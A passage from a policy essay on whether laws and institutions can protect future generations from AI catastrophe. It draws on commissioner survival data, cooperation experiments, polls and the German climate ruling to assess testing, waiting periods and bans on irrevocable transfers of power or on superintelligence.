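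The scores are rough, and Rose warns against reading much into small differences. Shoham's ability to delay bills counts three times, as an instrument, as a way to force a response and as access to the stage when parliament adopts a law. Rose leaves out staff and money because he could not find comparable figures, but an office with wide powers and only a handful of lawyers may achieve little. The scores also measure what an office may do, which can be very different from what it does. Fülöp's top score includes powers that he chose not to use.

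### Whether strong offices fall sooner

The two strongest offices on Rose's list both ended within about five years, while the Welsh one has lasted for ten. This might suggest that governments abolish any representative of future generations who has real power. If so, supporters of such offices have a serious problem, because only offices too weak to stop the repeal of an AI safety law would survive.

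Three offices cannot establish this. Even if powers had no effect on survival, there would be a one-in-six chance that three offices would happen to last in exactly the reverse order of their strength. The full list is more informative. Grouping the bodies in Rose's data by score gives this pattern:

| Score | Bodies | Ended by 2022 | Years that the ended bodies lasted |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 15–19 | 2 | 2 | 4, 5 |
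| 11–13 | 4 | 0 | – |
| 7–10 | 16 | 4 | 10, 11, 13, 26 |
| 5–6 | 3 | 3 | 3, 5, 7 |

The weakest bodies did as badly as the strongest. Rose concludes that both extremes "seem to live dangerously". Governments may regard a strong guardian as a political rival and a very weak one as a waste of money. The nine bodies that ended and the 16 that survived had the same average score, about 9.4. A fairer comparison leaves out the points for legal protection, which should itself make a body harder to abolish. The averages are then 8.3 for the bodies that ended and 7.9 for the survivors, a difference too small to mean much.

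The evidence that the strongest bodies are more likely to end rests on two cases. If nine of the 25 bodies had ended purely by chance, the probability that both of the strongest would be among them is 9/25 × 8/24, or 12%. The same calculation for the three weakest gives about 4%, so the evidence that weak bodies are more likely to end is slightly better. It is still not good, because one of the three, an earlier Welsh commissioner, was only ever a stopgap until the present office opened. Rose also writes that the four weakest bodies have all gone, but in his data five bodies tie for fourth-weakest at seven points. One, a Swiss committee, ended in 2018, and the other four still existed in 2022.

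An office's survival may depend more on the kind of power it has than on how much. Rose found only four bodies that could force a government to respond. The Hungarian commissioner could go to court and the Israeli one could delay bills, and both offices ended. The Welsh commissioner and the Belgian council can demand a written justification when a government rejects their advice, and both have survived, the Belgian council since 1997. Politicians might be more willing to explain their decisions than to have them delayed. This explanation is plausible and fits Tremmel's view that such bodies should propose measures rather than block them, but it rests on only four cases.

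Politics, rather than the offices' powers, could explain what happened in all three countries. Hungary's new rulers reorganised the whole system of parliamentary commissioners, and they might have demoted Fülöp even if he had caused them no trouble. Israel's commissioner's term ended as the government changed. In Wales, Labour passed the Act and led every government during the office's first ten years. A party seldom abolishes a prominent office it created, so the Welsh office's survival over that decade is little evidence of how it would fare under a government that disliked it.

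Having some legal basis seems to help a body survive, but there is no sign that a constitutional clause protects it better than a statute does. Three of the four bodies with no legal basis had ended by 2022, compared with three of the 11 based on decrees or internal rules and two of the eight based on ordinary statutes. Of the two linked to a constitution, one had ended and the other is the Hungarian deputy. But governments may give a firmer legal basis to bodies they already intend to keep, in which case the law did not cause the survival.

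Offices that last longer do not always achieve more. Shoham helped to pass dozens of laws in five years, while a committee can meet for 30 years without changing anything. For most public policy, an active office that lasts a few years may be worth more than an inactive one that lasts for decades. But an office that guards against an AI catastrophe would have to be in place, with its powers intact, in whichever year a company or a government decided to take the risk.

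## Whether voters neglect the future, and whether appointed representatives do better

Supporters of commissioners and supermajorities assume that ordinary voters would let someone take the risk. This assumption, Thompson's presentism, is the third premise of the argument for entrenched AI rules. Voters may be less selfish than it suggests. Experimenters have tested this by asking groups of strangers to leave money for strangers who will come after them.

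### A selfish minority

*Cooperating with the future* (2014), by Hauser, Rand and colleagues, describes an online game for American players. Each "generation" of five players shared a pool of 100 units. Each player could take up to 20 units, which were worth a dollar in total. If the group took 50 units or fewer, the pool refilled for the next generation. If it took more, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another, so the expected length of a game was five generations. Taking less never earned a player more money, because later players had no way to return the favour.

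When players chose freely, 68% took ten units or fewer, their fair share of the 50, but this was not enough to save the pools. The first group had already exhausted 14 of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation, and none survived to the fourth.

Hauser and colleagues then had other groups vote. Each player proposed an amount, and all five received the median proposal. All 20 pools survived until their games ended, even though a selfish player still had an incentive to propose 20.

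A rough calculation suggests that the voting rule itself could account for much of this. If 68% of players are considerate and groups form at random, the chance that all five members are considerate is 0.68<sup>5</sup>, or about 15%, while the chance that at least three are is about 81%. Voting also raised the share of considerate players, those who proposed ten units or fewer, to 88%, presumably because nobody had to fear that a greedy neighbour would waste their sacrifice. With that share, at least three of the five are considerate about 99% of the time.

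In this game, a minority of players posed the danger, and letting the majority decide for everyone countered it. If politics works the same way, future people need a vote that binds everyone more than they need protection from voters.

The vote had to bind everyone to work well. In another version, three players followed the median of their own proposals while the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, only 1.5% of pools survived 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84% under the full one. Hauser and colleagues liken the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty they consider too weak because it was only partially binding. A national AI law has a similar weakness if companies abroad can build the system it forbids.

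These players knew the limit, but nobody knows exactly how much risk from AI is too much. *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) tested a mild version of this uncertainty. The true limit was 40 units, but some players knew only that it lay between 30 and 50. Voting still kept the pools going, which is encouraging, but the players in this experiment all knew that a limit existed and that crossing it would be permanent. Voters deciding about AI disagree on both points. The players also had at most a dollar at stake, and no company was running advertisements to persuade them that the pool would refill.

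### A player who speaks for later groups

Researchers in Japan have tried a different remedy, which they call Future Design. Some of the people making a decision play the part of a future generation and argue for its interests. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (*Negotiating with the future*, 2016) tested the idea on students at Kochi University of Technology. Groups of three had up to ten minutes to choose between two options. Option A gave the group 3,600 yen but cut the amounts on offer to the next group by 900 yen. Option B gave the group 2,700 yen and left those amounts unchanged. Five groups made the choice in turn, and each could see what the earlier ones had chosen.

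Of the 25 groups without a spokesman, seven (28%) chose the sustainable option. In another 35 groups, one student was told to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow, and 21 of these groups (60%) chose it. The spokesman had no veto or extra vote, and lost money like everyone else if the group chose the sustainable option. But his presence seems to have changed the others' minds. In groups with a spokesman, 54% of the other members ended up favouring the sustainable option, compared with 28% of students in groups without a spokesman.

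Kamijo and colleagues used a questionnaire to identify students who generally like to share equally. The spokesman had the largest effect in groups where at least one member did not. None of the nine such groups without a spokesman chose the sustainable option, while 13 of the 21 with a spokesman did. When all three members liked to share equally, the spokesman made no clear difference.

This is the best experimental evidence that someone who speaks for future people can improve a decision, but it supports giving that person a say, not the power to block the decision. It also supports some of the worry about mandates. Of the 33 spokesmen whose final opinion was clear, ten favoured the option that hurt the people they were supposed to represent, and the later groups had no way to replace them.

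A 60% success rate would also be poor protection against an irreversible catastrophe. Only one of the seven sequences with a spokesman chose the sustainable option all five times. If a single selfish choice had ended the game, as it did for Hauser's players, the other six would have failed. Kamijo and colleagues add that Japanese students may have felt obliged to do what their professors seemed to want, and that players could see members of later groups in the waiting room. People making decisions today cannot see those who will be born in 2150.

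Later studies have mostly found smaller or less consistent effects. In *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 950 responses to an online survey in Taiwan. Half the respondents first answered questions that led them to imagine the lives of future people, which raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11%. Kuo and colleagues also report from earlier work that the method had a marked effect in rural Bangladesh but little in the country's cities, and that in another study it did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

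People's concern for future generations may depend on who those generations are. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two experiments with more than 3,000 participants, one of which used Japanese and Chinese nationality to define the groups. People made more sustainable choices when later members of their own group would benefit, and more selfish ones when the other group would. An AI safety rule protects the descendants of rivals as well as a country's own, so an appeal to "our grandchildren" may win more support than an appeal to humanity, but it may also make people less willing to accept a treaty with a rival.

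### Why voting worked in one game and failed in another

Hauser's results suggest that voting is a simpler solution than a spokesman. Katsuki and Hizen (2020), in *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?*, tested this with the Japanese game. Their 144 students voted without discussion. In some groups, each member had one vote. In others, one member or all three had a second vote to cast on behalf of later groups. Katsuki and Hizen then combined the individual votes by computer into millions of possible groups. The table compares their results with those of Kamijo and colleagues.

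| How the group decided | Sustainable choices |
|---|---:|
| Discussion, no spokesman | 28% |
| Discussion, one spokesman | 60% |
| Vote, one ballot each | 9% |
| Vote, one member has a second ballot for later groups | 15% |
| Vote, every member has a second ballot for later groups | 17% |

Students cast only about half of the extra ballots for the sustainable option. Katsuki and Hizen also describe an earlier experiment in which giving one player an extra ballot made some of the others more selfish. These players had been willing to share equally with the future but stopped once someone else had the job of protecting it. Members of a parliament with a commissioner for future generations might similarly leave the dangers of AI to the commissioner, even if she had no power to prevent those dangers.

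Katsuki and Hizen attribute the difference from Hauser's game to what most players wanted. Hauser's players could take ten units each and still leave a full pool, and most were content with that. The Japanese game had no middle option, and a selfish choice cost the next group 900 yen without ruining it. Most students preferred the money, so the selfish choice won under majority rule. Voting helps future people when most voters already care enough about them and works against them otherwise.

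AI catastrophe is more like Hauser's game because one bad decision could end everything. That may make voters more cautious, but only if they believe the stakes are that high. Voters who think a dangerous AI system would only leave the next generation a little worse off would see a choice more like the one in the Japanese game.

### When voters are short-sighted

Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* (Ogami 2024) reviewed 57 studies of how politicians, voters and lobbyists treat policies that impose burdens now and bring benefits later. In a British survey, most people gave future generations at least as much weight as their own when they judged policies, but in a German one, most thought the government should put present needs first.

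Distrust and uncertainty may explain voters' reluctance to bear costs for the future better than impatience does. In an American experiment on pensions, people who rejected long-term reforms did so mainly because they distrusted the government or found the policy's effects too uncertain. In another, people were more willing to pay higher taxes for infrastructure if the rules made it hard for politicians to divert the money. These results are some evidence for John and MacAskill's view that people accept costs more readily when a government's promise is hard to break.

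In Finland, people were willing to wait five or ten years for a policy's benefits, but their support fell sharply when the wait was 20 or 30 years, whether or not they trusted politicians. This is a difficulty for any rule whose main beneficiaries are not yet born.

Politicians are not always as short-sighted as theory predicts either. Some studies that Ogami reviewed found that governments pass fewer climate laws in election years, and others found no such pattern. One study of the United States House of Representatives found that members of both parties were more likely to vote for environmental laws just before an election. Members who received a lot of money from oil and gas companies tended to vote against such laws at other times but moved towards the public's view before elections, so voters were pushing them towards the long term against the influence of donors.

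### What people want from AI rules

Polls on AI suggest a similar gap between the public and its representatives. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank on technology, surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. About four in five chose the rules and fewer than one in ten chose speed. The question mentions a trade-off, though only vaguely. It also combines preventing catastrophe with data security, which many people care about because they want to keep their bank details from criminals.

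An autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute came closer to the subject. Nearly two-thirds said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. About one in 20 wanted fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so its wording deserves some suspicion, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a wide margin.

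Neither poll shows that respondents were thinking of future people. They may have wanted to protect themselves, which is all that the cost-benefit case for the living requires. But for the third premise, the motive matters less than the result. If a majority wants strict rules to protect itself, those rules also protect future people.

Actual votes are better evidence than polls, and on 3 November 2026 American voters could restrict part of the AI industry. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. But according to Capital B, opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution, much like the supporters of the Welsh commissioner's call for a pause. The results show that voters will turn down investment they expect to harm them, but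 they are little evidence of whether voters would accept higher costs to prevent a disaster that might never happen.

*Protecting Future Generations*, a survey of about 500 legal academics by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter, found that they also thought the law should protect future people considerably more than it does. Martínez and Winter named advanced AI among the dangers that made the subject urgent. The finding supports the view that existing law neglects the future, though law professors may overrate what law can do. It does not show whether legislatures neglect future people because voters are selfish or because legislatures ignore voters who are not.

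### Whom entrenchment would restrain

If most voters already want stricter AI rules than legislatures pass, the usual argument for entrenchment needs revising. In the parliament of 300, a two-thirds threshold changes the outcome only when between 151 and 199 members want to repeal the licensing law. With 150 or fewer, the law would survive without entrenchment, and 200 or more could repeal it anyway. If members voted as four-fifths of the public wished, 240 of them would keep the law and the threshold would make no difference. It would affect the outcome only if members stopped following the public or the public changed its mind.

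Lobbying could lead members to vote against what the public wants. A voter who wants strict AI rules also cares about taxes, schools and hospitals, and will rarely change her vote over a licensing law. A company whose profits depend on repeal will focus on little else. The threshold makes lobbying harder, because the company must win over 200 members instead of 151. Entrenchment of this kind protects the majority's wishes from its own representatives, so the objection that it frustrates democracy is much weaker.

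But companies sometimes support regulation. Ogami cites evidence that American firms lobby for climate rules when they expect their competitors to bear higher costs. Large AI companies that liked a weak licensing law could likewise use the threshold for amending it to keep it weak. A rule that lets a simple majority tighten the law but not loosen it would be safer against lobbying.

Entrenchment does less to restrain presidents, governors and ministers. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most powerful AI models, and the governor vetoed it. A high threshold for repeal could not have helped, because the bill never became law. Such a threshold also doesn't stop a minister from telling inspectors not to enforce a law.

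Rivalry between states is an even harder problem. Voters who want slower AI development may still support repealing safety rules when they hear that another country is about to overtake theirs. A national threshold for repeal can prevent a hasty vote, but it doesn't stop the rival from continuing. Hauser's partial vote failed for this reason, since the three players who restrained themselves could not save the pool from the other two. A rule would have to bind the rival too to reproduce the conditions in which voting worked.

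Appointed representatives do no better on this evidence. A commissioner can be lobbied and has no authority over foreign governments. Tasaki and Kameyama (2024) observe in *Considering Future Generations in Democratic Governance* that researchers have rarely assessed whether attempts to secure justice between generations succeed. The experiments show that a spokesperson can persuade people in the same room. If the public is already persuaded, a commissioner's most useful work would be to tell voters when their elected representatives are ignoring them.

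A referendum before any repeal would be a more direct safeguard, because the cautious majority would decide for itself. Companies could still pay for a campaign, but they would have to argue their case in public.

### When caution becomes expensive

All of this depends on public support lasting once people have to pay, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would. In several European surveys that Ogami reviewed, support for spending more on education fell considerably when people learned that pensions or unemployment benefits would have to be cut. In a Taiwanese survey that Kuo and colleagues cite, 87% of people wanted the government to subsidise electric scooters, but 45% refused to pay any more tax on fuel to protect the environment. Among those who would pay more, fewer than one in five would accept an increase above 6%.

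Even the voters in Hauser and colleagues' experiment saved the pool less often when they had to give up more of their possible earnings to do so. The researchers lowered the limit from 50 units to 40 or 30, and each cut of ten units reduced the chance that a pool survived by about 15 percentage points. Most groups still saved the pool, but the sums they gave up were only cents.

People might have to give up much more for an AI rule. Pollsters did not ask respondents whether they would keep a rule that closed the largest employer in their town or delayed a treatment for a parent's dementia by five years. Someone who chose safety over speed in 2025, when the benefits of speed were hard to picture, might answer differently if a particular drug were at stake. Support could also grow, since people who expect AI to take their jobs have a selfish reason to slow it down, but that support might disappear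 if AI companies offered them a share of the profits.

Suppose support for the licensing law falls from 80% to 45%, and parliament follows the public. The law's defenders then have 135 of the 300 votes, too few to save an ordinary law but enough to save an entrenched one. Entrenchment now overrules a majority that puts itself first, as supporters of entrenchment originally wanted. But a legislature cannot tell from a poll whether these voters resemble Ulysses or Bridget.

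Compensation might keep some of that support without overruling anyone. Ogami reports that American legislators from districts with many jobs in polluting industries were more willing to vote for carbon taxes when unemployment benefits were generous. In Germany, large payments to mining regions and companies helped win agreement to give up coal by 2038. A government could likewise pay workers and firms that lose income because of an AI rule, but it could not compensate patients who died waiting for a treatment the rule delayed.

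## Which AI rules the argument supports, and in what legal form

Some countries protect future people through posterity clauses, which are constitutional provisions that name future generations or their interests, without appointing anyone to speak for them. Araujo and Koessler (2021), in *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, searched every national constitution, past and present, for such clauses. Their 2022 summary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law forum, reported that 81 of 196 constitutions (41%) mentioned future generations in 2021. The number began to rise in the early 1990s, when many countries in Africa and eastern Europe were writing new constitutions.

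Older clauses about future generations are mostly in preambles, where they don't require anything. Newer ones usually give the state a duty, and they deal with the environment, natural resources, public finance or national values. Technology is not among these themes.

Few of the clauses have had much effect in court. As of 2022, Araujo and Koessler knew of no court that had enforced an explicit right of future generations. Norway's supreme court held that the country's environmental clause has legal force, but set a very high threshold for using it. In Brazil, a supreme court judge invoked future generations when she ordered the government to produce a plan against deforestation within 60 days, but a colleague then paused the case. A 2025 Verfassungsblog article warns that commentators often read rights into clauses that do not grant any.

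*Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"* argues that a duty on the state can protect future people without giving rights to anyone who does not yet exist. This would suit an AI rule, which could require a government to keep powerful systems under control without naming a future claimant. But someone alive must still be able to take the government to court to enforce the duty.

### The German climate ruling

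Germany has shown how this can work. Article 20a of its constitution, the Basic Law, requires the state to protect the environment, partly out of responsibility to future generations. A 2019 climate law required greenhouse gas emissions to fall 55% below 1990 levels by 2030 and set yearly limits until then. The government was to set the limits for later years by decree in 2025. People from Germany, Bangladesh and Nepal, some of them children, challenged the law together with two environmental associations. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled unanimously in its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021).

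Most of the complainants' arguments failed. The associations could not sue as "advocates of nature" because German law gives nobody standing in that role. The court also found that parliament had not broken its duty to protect life and health, since its measures were not plainly unsuitable. The judges said this duty extends to future generations, but only as a general obligation of the state, because people not yet born have no rights today.

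The argument that succeeded was about the German complainants' own freedom after 2030. It had five steps:

1. The constitution requires Germany to stop adding to global warming eventually. Parliament had defined the goal itself when it adopted the Paris Agreement's target of well below 2°C, and preferably 1.5°C.
2. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, so Germany can emit only a limited amount more. An official advisory council put this budget at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020, for a two-thirds chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C.
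3. The 2019 law allowed almost all of that by 2030. The remainder would barely last another year.
4. Nearly everything people do still causes emissions, so the state might then have to restrict travel, work and business severely and at short notice.
5. The 2019 law was therefore already limiting people's freedom in the 2030s. The court called this an "advance interference-like effect", which parliament had to justify while it could still change course.

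The judges concluded that one generation may not use up most of the budget, make little of the effort, and leave the next to make drastic cuts. They objected to the lack of a proper plan for the years after 2030, but let the limits up to 2030 stand because estimates of the budget were too uncertain to serve as an exact legal standard. A single government decree in 2025 was not enough and might come too late, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021). The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to write better rules. Parliament acted within months and raised the 2030 target to 65%.

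The judges accepted something close to Thompson's presentism. They said the constitution protects the environment because election cycles favour the short term and future generations have no voice in politics. But the people who won the case were all alive, and a 15-year-old could show that the law threatened her own life at 25. The court therefore did not have to guess what the unborn want or solve the non-identity problem.

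Part of the ruling's reasoning would not carry over from climate change to AI, because the Basic Law sets no goal for AI and AI has no budget that one generation can use up. Another principle in the ruling, which the judges took from a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor, fits better. Under this principle, when a law accepts a risk of serious harm to basic rights, parliament may have to keep that risk as small as possible. A young German could argue that a law allowing companies to build AI systems they may be unable to control accepts such a risk to her life and her vote.

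The court also allowed later parliaments to adopt a weaker climate goal, but they must do so openly, through legislation, and must justify the change unless new research shows that warming is less harmful than feared. The same approach to AI would be a mild form of entrenchment, in which a simple majority could relax a safety rule but would have to give a court good reasons.

### What international law adds

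International law offers future people less protection. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, the International Court of Justice described present generations as trustees of humanity who should pass on dignified living conditions. But it treated equity between generations as a guide for interpreting other rules, not as an obligation in its own right under the climate treaties. Governments therefore have to consider future people only when carrying out their existing duties.

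Those duties came from the climate treaties, human rights law and customary law, which consists of practices that states accept as binding. Under customary law, a state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent significant harm to the environment. A state that does so complies even if the harm still happens. States have no comparable treaty on AI catastrophe, so an international judge deciding such a case would have hardly any rules to which an interpretive principle could apply.

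In the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), governments promised to use new and emerging technologies and to reduce the risks through "effective, inclusive and equitable governance at all levels". The rest of the paragraph containing this promise is mostly about sharing technology and skills between countries. The Declaration does not mention AI and is not legally binding.

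Negotiators also weakened the wording. The United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) referred to the "rights" of future generations to thrive, but the final text refers only to their "opportunity" to do so. Governments only took note of a proposal to appoint a special envoy for future generations. They will review progress in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028. Until then, a government could cite the Declaration to support either an AI licensing law or spreading powerful AI as widely as possible.

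### AI in constitutions and statutes

No national constitution in force appears to contain a rule on AI safety. Chile's constitution has had a related clause since 2021. It requires scientific and technological development to serve people and gives special protection to brain activity.

The proposed Greek clause would go further by naming AI. The Press Project's *New Democracy proposes changes to 30 constitutional articles* gives a fuller version that adds that AI must serve freedom and wellbeing "so that risks are mitigated". According to The Star's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* (2026), the government's lead lawmaker on the revision expected the changes to act as a long-term guardrail. Skai.gr reported that in September, 161 members voted for the clause, 95 voted against and 37 answered "present", declining to take a side for now. The clause went through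 to the next parliament, where it will need 180 votes because it received fewer than that in this one. If the next parliament is divided in the same way, supporters will have to win over about half of the members who answered "present".

A separate proposal in the Greek revision, for Article 21, would have the state consider justice between generations when it plans public policy. It received the same vote as the AI clause. Neither clause mentions both AI and future generations. Judges could read the two together, but neither prohibits anyone from building or releasing a particular system.

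In the United States, the main AI safety laws are ordinary state statutes. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. Neither law requires a company to get permission before releasing an AI system. Each state's legislature can repeal its law, and Congress could override both.

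California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Later legislatures could still respond to an incident on that scale. The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold that will become outdated as developers learn to get more from less computing power. The legislature anticipated this and required officials to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. A supermajority requirement would make those updates much harder to adopt.

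Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) why safety advocates asked for so little. He recalls that AI was advancing much faster than legislatures work and few policymakers yet saw it as more than an ordinary technology, so his company and others concentrated on measures that would keep options open, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. By June 2026 he no longer thought these were enough.

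*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for legislation on the most advanced developers. These developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

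Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. Amodei also has critics who want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down.

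The charge of capture is more convincing for some of these proposals than for others. Tests and paperwork cost a small developer proportionately more than a large one, but the wait would probably do most harm to whichever company had the strongest model, because its rivals could use the time to catch up. A rule that helps Anthropic could still make everyone safer, but if that judgment is wrong, entrenchment would make the mistake more harmful because the rule would be harder to change.

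### Four tests

Four questions help to separate the AI rules that future generations can justify from those they cannot:

- Does the rule prevent a harm that later people could not undo?
- Do nearly all later people have an interest in it, whatever their values?
- Can officials lift the restriction once a system has proved safe?
- Can later voters review the rule itself?

No court uses this list, but each question responds to an objection. A later majority can deal with a reversible harm, so there is little reason to restrict that majority. The unborn can't give anyone a mandate, but a widely shared interest partly makes up for that. Allowing a rule to be reviewed and lifted limits how long later people have to live with their predecessors' mistakes.

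The table applies the tests to two of Amodei's proposals and to two stricter rules.

| Rule | Irreversible harm? | Shared interest? | Can officials lift it? | Can voters review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, for each system that passes | Yes |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a stronger model helps build the next | Possibly | Yes | Yes, it ends by itself | Yes |
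| Ban on giving government powers to AI irrevocably | Yes | Yes | Seldom necessary | Yes, by a demanding procedure |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Yes | Only partly | No | No |

### Outside testing before release

A testing law would bar a company from releasing a powerful system until independent experts had examined it for dangerous abilities. A release can become irreversible once people copy the system, but testers also find many ordinary faults that the company could repair later. The argument from future generations therefore supports only the tests for catastrophic dangers.

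Whatever else people value, they will want to know whether a system is dangerous, so testing easily meets the condition of a shared interest. Deciding what counts as a pass is harder. If 20 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, a test that catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also fails 10% of the safe ones will stop 16 dangerous systems, miss four, and stop 98 safe ones. About six in seven of the systems that fail would be safe. A stricter pass mark would catch more of the dangerous systems but hold back more of the safe ones. Evaluators will need to adjust the mark as their methods improve, which they could not easily do if a constitution fixed it.

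The argument can therefore justify a short constitutional duty, with the details left to ordinary law. The state would have to ensure that independent experts examine any system whose release could cause an irreversible catastrophe. As with the duty to protect life in the German case, parliament would choose the method, and judges would intervene only if it required no tests or plainly useless ones. A simple majority could still repeal a bad testing law but would have to replace it.

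Critics who fear regulatory capture would reply that large companies could influence the testers, and that the clause would stop voters from abolishing testing. People who think the interests of the living are enough would call the clause unnecessary, because a test before release protects today's public first. They have a good case, since testing costs far less than a ban and most Americans already tell pollsters they want safety rules. The rule also doesn't cover damage a system can do inside a company before release, which is a good reason for Amodei's proposal to put evaluators there.

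### A wait before a stronger model helps build the next

The proposed wait between models addresses the danger that AI will improve faster than people can check it. If each model helps to design its successor, a hidden fault in one could pass to the next and become harder to find. The wait would give evaluators time to look for such faults, but nobody knows whether 60 or 90 days would be enough to find one that could lead to a permanent loss of control. The wait itself would do very little harm to people born a century from now.

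A 90-day wait that is mild today could become very strict if research speeds up. A company that would otherwise produce a new model every six months would produce one every nine months, or four in three years instead of six. If AI speeds up research so much that a new model takes only a month, the company would produce one every four months, or nine in three years instead of 36. Lawmakers in 2026 cannot tell whether that strictness will be needed or the danger will have passed by then.

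The length of the wait is mostly a guess, so it belongs in a regulation that officials can change, under a statute that expires unless parliament renews it. The interests of future generations do not justify requiring a two-thirds majority to change that number.

The argument supports a treaty better than a national law, because a country that imposes a waiting period alone lets its rivals overtake it. The German judges would not let their government excuse itself by pointing to emissions elsewhere, although Germany produces only about 2% of the world's carbon dioxide. Their reasoning is less persuasive for AI. Every tonne that Germany saves reduces warming slightly, whatever other countries do, but a careful company's pause may achieve nothing if a careless competitor takes the lead. A treaty could also require a year's notice of withdrawal, so that a country could not leave in time to spare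 a company a 90-day wait.

Some critics would still object to the deaths caused by waiting. If a year's delay leads to 30 million deaths, as in the earlier example, a 90-day wait leads to about 7.4 million. The wait would then have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points to save more living people than it lost, and would have to do so again for each new model. People who think AI is extremely dangerous would object that 90 days is far too short.

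### A ban on giving away government powers for good

Governments may soon let AI systems run tax offices, benefit payments or air defences. A ban on irrevocable transfers of power would allow this as long as an elected government could take the power back. But it would forbid parliament, for example, from putting the army under an AI system designed to reject human orders.

A transfer of this kind is irreversible by definition. Later people have an interest in preventing it whatever they think of AI, because a reversible arrangement lets them decide whether to go on being governed by machines. Officials would seldom need to lift the ban, because a government can get nearly all the benefits of AI from an arrangement it can cancel. One exception is a promise that is useful because nobody can break it. For example, two hostile countries might want a disarmament treaty enforced by an AI system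 that neither can switch off. The ban could allow such arrangements for a fixed term, but only if engineers could be confident that the system would stop at the end of it.

Of the four rules, this one has the best claim to a place in a constitution. An ordinary statute would be too weak, because a parliament that wanted to give its powers away could repeal it the same day. Holmes's defence of constitutional limits applies directly, since the ban stops one electorate from taking choices away from all later ones. The German idea of an advance effect on freedom also fits, because a 20-year-old could complain, without claiming to speak for anyone unborn, that a transfer today would make her vote worthless at 60. Germany may not need a new clause, because its constitution already provides that all state authority comes from the people and bars any amendment that would affect that principle.

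The ban should be amendable because drafters make mistakes, even though an unamendable ban would restrict little except the destruction of democracy. A clause that reserved government for "humans", for example, could one day wrongly exclude digital minds. Requiring two successive parliaments and a referendum to approve any change would let voters correct the wording while preventing a single frightened parliament from giving power away.

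The clause would work less well against a gradual loss of control. Without ever deciding to hand over power, ministers might dismiss the staff whose work an AI system now does, then find that they cannot switch the system off without stopping pension payments. The constitution could require each ministry to run its essential services without AI for a few days every year, much as hospitals test their backup generators. A court could easily check whether a ministry had done this.

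Goldstein and Salib, who trust ordinary liberal institutions to prevent lock-in, would probably expect the clause to make little difference. It is reasonable to doubt that anyone would need the clause often, but having it would impose very little burden. Gosseries would still deny that later citizens owe the dead any duty to keep it, although those citizens could keep it because it was useful. The clause also needs no mandate from the unborn, because it lets each later electorate speak for itself.

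### A permanent ban on superintelligence

A permanent ban on superintelligence would aim to prevent harms that nobody could undo, since superintelligence could cause extinction, lock-in or a permanent loss of control. The ban does much worse on the other tests because it would deny later people the benefits of superintelligence even if the technology became safe. An ordinary statute would not make the ban permanent, since the next parliament could repeal it. An unamendable clause would bind voters in 2100 to a decision made by people who had never seen such a system.

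Future generations' interests support a ban that ends on stated conditions better than a permanent one, as the comparison of delays with permanent bans also suggested. A law could forbid building superintelligence until independent experts had shown that people could control it and shut it down, and until parliament had agreed.

This ban deserves strong protection, because a hasty repeal could be the last important decision people ever make. Greece's requirement of votes in two successive parliaments may suit it better than a two-thirds threshold. If each parliament had an independent 20% chance of containing a majority for rash repeal, both would have one only 4% of the time. In practice the chances would not be fully independent, because an arms race can outlast an election, but voters could still vote out the members who had supported repeal. Once a system had proved safe, a majority that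 lasted through one election could lift the ban, and 140 members could not block it indefinitely.

A national ban would also need a treaty, since a superintelligence built abroad could be just as dangerous. Inspectors would have to enter laboratories and monitor large computing centres. Bostrom's warning about the controls needed to enforce a long ban applies to these inspections, so the treaty should limit the inspectors' powers and give those powers an expiry date as well.

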